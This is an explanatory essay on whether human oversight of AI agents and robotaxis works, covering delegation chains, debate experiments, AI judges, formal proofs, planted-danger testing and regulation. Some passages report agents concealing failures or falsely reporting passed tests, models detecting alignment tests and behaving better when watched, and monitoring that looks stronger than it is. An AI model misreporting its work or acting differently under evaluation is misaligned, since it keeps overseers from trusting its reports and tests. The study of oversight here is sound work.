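A reversible action can set off an irreversible one. An agent might change one setting in a billing program, which then sends 10,000 wrong invoices at midnight. A developer can reverse the edit the next morning but can't unsend the invoices. This is a weakness in any rule that exempts edits from review, as Claude Code's automated mode does for files within a project.

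The chance to undo something can also expire. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and somebody discovers the damage 31 days after it happened, no clean copy is left. Version control keeps everything, but by the time anyone notices a bad change, other people may have built on it, and removing it could break their work.

A company can pause only the agents it runs. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, shared platforms where several organisations follow agreed rules, and the open internet, where nobody has overall authority. If a purchasing agent orders 5,000 chairs instead of 50 from another company's sales agent, pausing the purchasing agent doesn't cancel the order. A shared platform's rules might let the buyer withdraw, but on the open internet the buyer may have to rely on the seller's goodwill.

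### Agents that start other agents

Waymo added about 1,500 cars to its fleet between February and November 2026, so it had nine months to hire and train people. An employer can start that many software agents in an afternoon if it can pay for the computing.

Some agents can also start others. If an agent splits a task among three helpers, and each helper and each of their helpers does the same, one request produces 40 agents, including the first. The person who made the request may see only the first. Reid and colleagues list populations of replicating agents as a possible failure of such systems.

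Even in ordinary delegation between software agents, instructions can get lost as they are passed down. A remote assistant doesn't have this problem because they deal with one car directly. Mitchell and colleagues point out that when separate agents plan, carry out and evaluate a task, important information may disappear before a person sees any output.

Suppose the developer's request includes the restriction "do not contact customers", and each agent that delegates work has a 95 percent chance of passing the restriction on to each helper. The chance that it reaches an agent three handovers down is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. On average, about four of the 27 agents at the bottom would be working without the restriction, and the developer would have no reason to suspect this.

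The developer can avoid this by giving the helpers no access to the email system, so they can't use it, whatever they've been told. A cap on the number of agents, or on what they may spend, can limit them roughly as a factory's output limits a robot fleet, but somebody has to remember to set the cap.

Copying helps the overseer too. An employer with 1,000 agents can run 1,000 copies of an automated reviewer, but Waymo cannot copy its staff. The copies will tend to miss the same things, though.

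### Mistakes that nobody sees

People in Wuhan noticed immediately when Baidu's cars stopped in the road. Passengers, other drivers and cameras on school buses help catch bad driving without the robotaxi company having to organise them. Software agents have fewer witnesses, which is partly why the false police tip went unreported for 81 days.

A flaw in a program can stay hidden much longer. Suppose an agent writes a program in March 2026 that calculates interest correctly on every day except February 29. It would run for nearly two years before producing a wrong result, and by then the developer who approved it might have left.

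Slow discovery also lets flaws pile up:

*undiscovered flaws = new flaws per month × months until somebody notices each one*

If a team's agents introduce ten serious flaws a month that get past review, and each takes six months to surface, the code contains about 60 undiscovered flaws at any time. If the agents then write five times as much code with the same error rate, that number rises to about 300. If robots made ten driving errors a month and somebody noticed each one within a day, there would rarely be even one unnoticed error.

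Agents can make problems harder to discover by giving misleading accounts of their work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents that conceal failures in their reports or misrepresent what their tools returned. For example, an agent might report that a test passed when it had failed. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that reviewing outputs is not enough and that people need to assess an agent's actions while it runs.

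They are right about the test, because somebody watching the run could see it fail. But live oversight wouldn't help much with the interest calculation, because someone who watched the agent write the faulty line would see the same thing as a later reviewer, with less time to think about it.

### When the overseer cannot judge the work

Nearly any driver with a clear view could have answered the question about the school bus in Austin, so a company can hope to prevent such mistakes with better cameras, better questions or more rest. None of these helps an overseer who can see an agent's work clearly but doesn't know enough to judge it.

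How serious this is depends on the task. Reid and colleagues regard software engineering as unusually favourable because programs can test the results and errors surface quickly, though this holds only for errors that somebody thought to test for. Legal work needs a qualified lawyer to check it. A long-range plan may have no correct answer to compare it with, and an early mistake affects every later step. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being sound, a 100-step plan has only a 37 percent chance of containing no mistake.

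Even an expert overseer may be unable to judge an agent's work. An employer can hire a lawyer to check a contract, but once agents do better legal work than the best lawyers, no person will be more qualified than the agents to check it.

### Does debate help people judge?

Researchers in scalable oversight have tried to help people judge answers by having two AI systems argue for opposite ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The questions came from ten subjects in science and technology that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research.

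Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each with three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison experiment, a single copy argued for one answer, which was sometimes false. This setup is closer to ordinary work with an agent, where the agent that did the work gives the only account of it.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
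|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, unlike the single adviser. Chance alone would produce a gain as large as debate's only about three times in 100. Carro and colleagues see this as support for using debate to help humans oversee more capable systems.

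The gain is less impressive than it looks. With two statements to choose from, a coin toss is right half the time, so people who started at 41.3 percent would probably have gained almost nine points by guessing again. If there were 92 judges, which would fit the published percentages, the final 57.6 percent has a margin of error of about ten points either way and isn't clearly better than a coin toss. The groups that took a weighted vote did better but were still wrong about a third of the time.

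Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question improved people's answers to a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, and they conclude that the benefit carries over. Their statistics don't support this, because the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have been talked out of some correct ones. Discussion among several judges could also lead them away from correct answers. When the judges on a panel were similar, outnumbered judges gave way more often if they were right than if they were wrong, even when those who were right had been more confident. On mixed panels, outnumbered judges gave way more often if they were wrong.

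An earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023) may help explain the poor results with a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the human judges' mistakes in that experiment arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A second debater has a reason to point out what the first left out.

Debate may still fail to keep up as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises tests by Engels and colleagues (2025), who had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, including one about hidden backdoors in code. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

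### AI judges struggle too

If people cannot judge the work, an employer could ask another AI system to judge it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can recognise a promising research proposal, which is one part of a safety researcher's job. Each model compared two proposals and had to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

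These researchers struggled to agree. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53 percent of the time. Discussion alone didn't help, and the figure afterwards was 49 percent. Agreement reached 68 percent only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons.

Baig and colleagues therefore built their test from confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that experts agree on these 77 percent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. The other 18 scored as low as 41 percent, and none clearly beat guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model's true score could be about ten points higher or lower.

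Simple biases caused some of the models' difficulties. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The second bias seems to have lowered Fable 5's score a lot. It scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Developers can probably fix a fault like this, so the gap between models and experts may close soon.

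A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. People spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The objection has some merit, because Fable 5's score rose from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest.

Even a higher score on the benchmark could show only that a model has caught up with human reviewers, not that it has overtaken them. The benchmark rewards agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

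AI systems do much better at safety research when somebody can measure the result. In another project from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten alignment failures that already have public tests, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best training methods significantly reduced these failures and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Agents may soon produce safety research faster than people or models can judge which of it is worth pursuing.

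### Proofs that nobody has to read

An overseer can sometimes check a piece of work without understanding it, for example by following a short procedure that exposes most false claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes two ways this can fail: the procedure may pass a false claim even when the person follows it correctly, or the person may follow it incorrectly.

Suppose a check done correctly still passes 20 percent of false claims, and a person botches one check in ten and lets the claim through. A false claim then passes a single check 28 percent of the time. It passes three independent checks 2.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent if the person made no mistakes.

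Formal checking removes nearly all human slips by having a computer do the checking. A person writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The program can do this without understanding why the proof works, and its reliability doesn't decline over a long proof.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. It can be written in one line:

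*if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½*

Here *ζ* is the Riemann zeta function and *s* is a complex number. The proof was far longer, at 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading a line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to finish it.

The computer checks took about a day. On November 21, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still called the proof a claimed one. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the same day, after several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also confirmed a later version of only 76,000 lines, which the same reader could read in under three weeks.

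Alpöge was closest to the work and guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reported in a later post. People can still check the result without relying on the model's claims.

People still have to check the theorem statement. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but a mathematician must confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. That is a small job compared with reading the proof, and it doesn't grow as proofs get longer.

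Most work is harder to specify. A developer who wants a program to sort a list of numbers might require each number to be at least as large as the one before it. A program that deletes the list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The developer also has to require that the sorted list contain exactly the original numbers.

Two conditions are enough to define correct sorting, but nobody could write a complete list of conditions for handling customers' complaints fairly or choosing a good research proposal. Even in software, a proof that a program never sends passwords over the internet wouldn't show that it never writes them to a file that others can read. Formal checking lets people stop reading the work, but they then depend on having specified the right conditions.

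### Systems that suspect a test

A car drives the same way whether or not a regulator is watching, unless somebody programs it to do otherwise, as Volkswagen did with diesel engines that ran cleaner during emissions tests. Waymo's record is therefore useful evidence of how the same software will drive tomorrow on the same streets.

Language models can respond to unintended signs that they are being tested, such as an implausible company name or a password left in too convenient a place. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment test, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

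A model that voices this suspicion may not behave differently because of it, but if it does, tests can make it look much safer than it is. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in one task in 1,000 when it treats the task as a test, and in one in 100 when it doesn't. If it suspects 90 percent of tests but only 10 percent of real tasks, it will commit about two violations per 1,000 tasks in tests and about nine in real use. An employer that planned its human review around the test results would have prepared for about a fifth of the violations.

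## How can an outsider tell whether human oversight works?

A company can test its own agents, even if the agents sometimes suspect they are being tested. Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish, and robotaxi companies have published little about how well their remote staff do their job.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles, and Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles. His office accused the companies of hiding how autonomous their cars are.

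### Why the companies withheld the numbers

Most of the companies cited trade secrets, according to the replies that accompany Interiano's letter. Waymo argued that competitors would learn from the figures how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to expand. Nuro added that detailed answers could create security weaknesses. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" and offered a private briefing, while Tesla skipped the question.

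May Mobility and Waymo also argued that the public would learn little from the numbers. May Mobility said that its software changes so fast that old rates don't predict new ones, and that companies don't all count sessions the same way. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding how its software performs, partly because its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers.

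Waymo has a point that raw counts can mislead. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week without a driver. Suppose they send staff 200,000 requests in that time, staff answer 40,000 of them before the car has found its own solution, and 4,000 of those answers change what the car does. Waymo could then truthfully report one request every 20 miles, one answer every 100 miles or one changed plan every 1,000 miles.

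But besides a raw count, Markey had asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo's objection doesn't apply to that share. The information about requests, at least, isn't hard to find, because Waymo records them in detail by city and time of day.

Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding some data than others. A list of the obstacles that confuse a car could show a rival where the software is weak, but the share of unsafe plans that staff reject would reveal much less.

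A company can also show sensitive figures to an outside auditor. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites and confirmed that its practices followed the AVSC guide. According to Waymo, the audit covered training, daily procedures and whether the staff were assisting or driving. Those are worth checking, but a well-trained person who follows every procedure can still give the wrong answer, and Waymo reports no error rate from the audit.

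In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. He and the companies therefore disagree more about how much evidence the public should get than about whether cars should use remote assistance.

### Figures that would tell the public more

**Requests per mile or task** show how much a service depends on people. A falling rate may mean that the software has improved, or that engineers have raised the threshold at which the car requests help. When Waymo cars illegally passed school buses without requesting help, those errors added nothing to the rate. The rate is of little use unless the company also reports how often its cars make serious mistakes without requesting help. A developer can lower a coding agent's requests per task by letting it put ten commands into one script, which needs only one approval.

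**The slowest response times** matter more than the average. If staff answer 95 requests in five seconds each and five more in five minutes each, the average is about 20 seconds, even though some cars stood in traffic for five minutes. Markey asked for the average and the worst case, measured from the car's request until a person began to deal with it. The companies that gave figures mostly reported the network delay instead. A company could also hide slow cases by measuring only from when a staff member opens the request, or by leaving out requests that passengers abandoned while they waited.

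**Performance in a surge** needs to be reported separately because yearly figures hide it. A company might answer 2 million requests a year in five seconds each, and another 5,000 during a blackout in ten minutes each. Its average for the year would be only about 6.5 seconds. The slow answers would make up a quarter of one percent of the total, so the company would still meet a promise to answer 99 percent of requests within five seconds.

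An outsider would need the response times for the worst hour of the year, or for a drill in which hundreds of simulated cars need help at once. Staff would look better prepared than they are if they knew the drill's date, or if the simulated emergency were always a power cut.

Stopped cars provide a separate check on surges. In January 2026, Senator Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report miles travelled and unplanned stops (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Police and transit agencies keep their own records of blocked streets, so a company would find it harder to understate how often its cars stop than how often its remote staff answer slowly. It could still argue about how long a car must stand still before the stop counts.

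Human answers can be highly accurate even when staff contribute nothing. If 100 of 10,000 proposed plans are unsafe, someone who approves every plan is right 99 percent of the time. The company should therefore report separately how often staff approve unsafe plans and how often they reject safe ones.

A company's own audits could overstate how well its staff perform if the company chose easy sessions or counted an answer as correct whenever nothing went wrong afterwards. An outside auditor could avoid this by choosing the sessions and judging each scene before seeing the staff member's answer.

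**The catch rate on planted dangers** is the most direct measure of whether people stop what they should, because the tester knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers shows that this is practical for coding agents. A robotaxi company such as Waymo could occasionally put a training recording with an unsafe plan into the live queue, without sending the worker's response to any car. A company could inflate the catch rate by planting obvious dangers, warning the staff or testing only its best people.

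### How many planted dangers are enough?

Suppose a reviewer stops all of 29 independent planted dangers. If the reviewer's true catch rate were 90 percent, the chance of a perfect score would be:

*0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percent*

A reviewer with a catch rate below 90 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of stopping all 29, so an outsider can be 95 percent confident that the catch rate is at least 90 percent. Stopping 28 out of 28 would fall just short of that confidence, because a reviewer with a 90 percent catch rate would have a 5.2 percent chance of doing so.

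If the reviewer misses one of the 29, the result supports a catch rate of only about 85 percent. With one miss, it takes 46 trials to show 90 percent, and many more to show a higher rate.

| Catch rate to show with 95% confidence | Trials if the reviewer misses none | Trials if the reviewer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Good reviewers often fail the shortest version of this test. A reviewer who stops 95 percent of dangers has only a 23 percent chance of stopping 29 in a row. A single miss is therefore a reason to run a longer test rather than to dismiss the reviewer.

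The tester has to fix the number of trials beforehand. If a company plans 29 trials but adds 17 whenever there is exactly one miss, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 90 percent will pass about 7 percent of the time. If the company runs the 29-trial test five times and publishes only the best result, the same reviewer has a 21 percent chance of a perfect score. An outsider therefore needs to know about every test the company ran, including any it didn't publish.

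The dangers also have to vary. A reviewer who recognises one command that deletes a database will probably recognise 29 copies of it, but may still miss an email that leaks customers' data. Even a varied test covers only the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant.

Testing one person properly takes a long time. If only one request in 200 is planted, to avoid putting the person on guard, 29 planted requests require 5,800 requests in total. A developer who answers 60 prompts a day would need 97 working days to answer them all. Twenty developers could do it in a week, but the result would describe the team as a whole and might hide one member who approves everything.

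An automated reviewer can judge hundreds of planted dangers in an afternoon, so a company can measure the reviewer's catch rate much more precisely than a person's. The hard part is then writing hundreds of varied, realistic dangers.

### Do the rules demand proof?

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. Zoox has an exemption from NHTSA that permits it to use remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements, but the exemption applies only to that company.

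NHTSA is preparing new guidance for automated vehicles. It will publish drafts one topic at a time and accept comments for at least a year, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that remote assistance will be among the topics. The guidance would give companies a common starting point, but they would not have to follow it.

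In June 2026 the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing automated vehicles. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that industry comments suggested few companies would join, and that safety advocates doubted a voluntary programme could be comprehensive enough.

In March, Senator Edward J. Markey promised a bill that would set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications, network delay, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In May, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a different bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which covers trucks and other commercial vehicles but not robotaxis. Its main provisions would require remote drivers to hold the right licence and remote staff to work in the United States, and would count time spent monitoring a truck as driving time, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles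 Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

These rules could change how Aurora works. The company requires its remote assistants to have only an ordinary driving licence, but Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) reports that they would need a commercial one. Current rules also limit drivers who carry goods to 11 hours of driving between rest periods, and Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, including breaks. The company might argue that people who only respond to requests are not monitoring anything.

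Sidley thinks the location rule probably reflects concerns about overseas staff raised at a Senate hearing. The rule would not have prevented the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, because that answer came from Michigan.

Accounts differ on whether the bill would require a limit on how many trucks one person could cover. Cannon (2026), in *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, wrote before the vote that the Department of Transportation would have to set a maximum. Peters and colleagues, writing after the vote, say an advisory committee would make recommendations on such limits, among other subjects. If they are right, there may never be a maximum.

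The bill comes closest to requiring proof with its "safety case", a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. But a truck could meet this standard because its software is excellent, even if its remote staff were careless. The public would then be safe enough, but still not know whether the staff could cope when the software failed.

The bill was still unfinished when the existing transport law neared its September 30 expiry. Roads & Bridges' *Senate Proposes IIJA Extension* describes a Senate proposal to extend that law until December 11.

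California checks remote assistants more closely. Nuro says the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits, and Zoox cites the department's rules as a standard for its training. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) describes a further bill that, as of April, would create duties concerning remote assistants and emergency procedures, with civil penalties for violations.

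California requires driverless car companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. An outsider can measure this, since a fire department can test it by phoning. Still, a company could meet the requirement with someone who answers promptly but has no way to move the car.

In late 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that allowed one remote safety officer to cover at most three driverless taxis. An inspector can check this by counting, but the count doesn't show whether the officer notices problems. Waymo's 43 vehicles per person would far exceed the limit, although its staff do a different job.

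Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, so assigning a person is not enough. The provider must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

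Regulators can enforce the word "effectively" in Article 14, but the article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require providers to plant errors and count how many of them people notice. A provider might claim to comply by supplying a stop button, a clear manual and a warning about bias, but people may not intervene even when they can. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands, although they could have rejected every one. Article 14 also doesn't cover many coding agents, because they fall outside the high-risk category.

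An amendment to the law postponed companies' duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What an outside review found at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in its *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20.

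METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, even if every statement they read was true. This is a stronger argument for outside access than the robotaxi companies' refusals, because the figures those companies withheld could be good or bad.

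METR's reason for accepting the low risk will also weaken over time. If the models are safe mostly because they cannot yet do enough damage, the company will have to rely more on monitoring as they become more capable, and METR already considers that monitoring weaker than it looked.

Anthropic could let outsiders judge its monitoring without publishing sensitive examples. An independent tester could plant harmful actions among the agents' real ones, then publish how many it planted, how many the monitoring caught, how quickly a person responded and how many times the company had taken the test. Because the tester would supply the harmful actions, the result wouldn't depend on whether the agents behave better when they suspect a test. The result could still be misleading if the monitoring relied on a model that recognised the planted actions as a test and checked them more carefully than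 usual.
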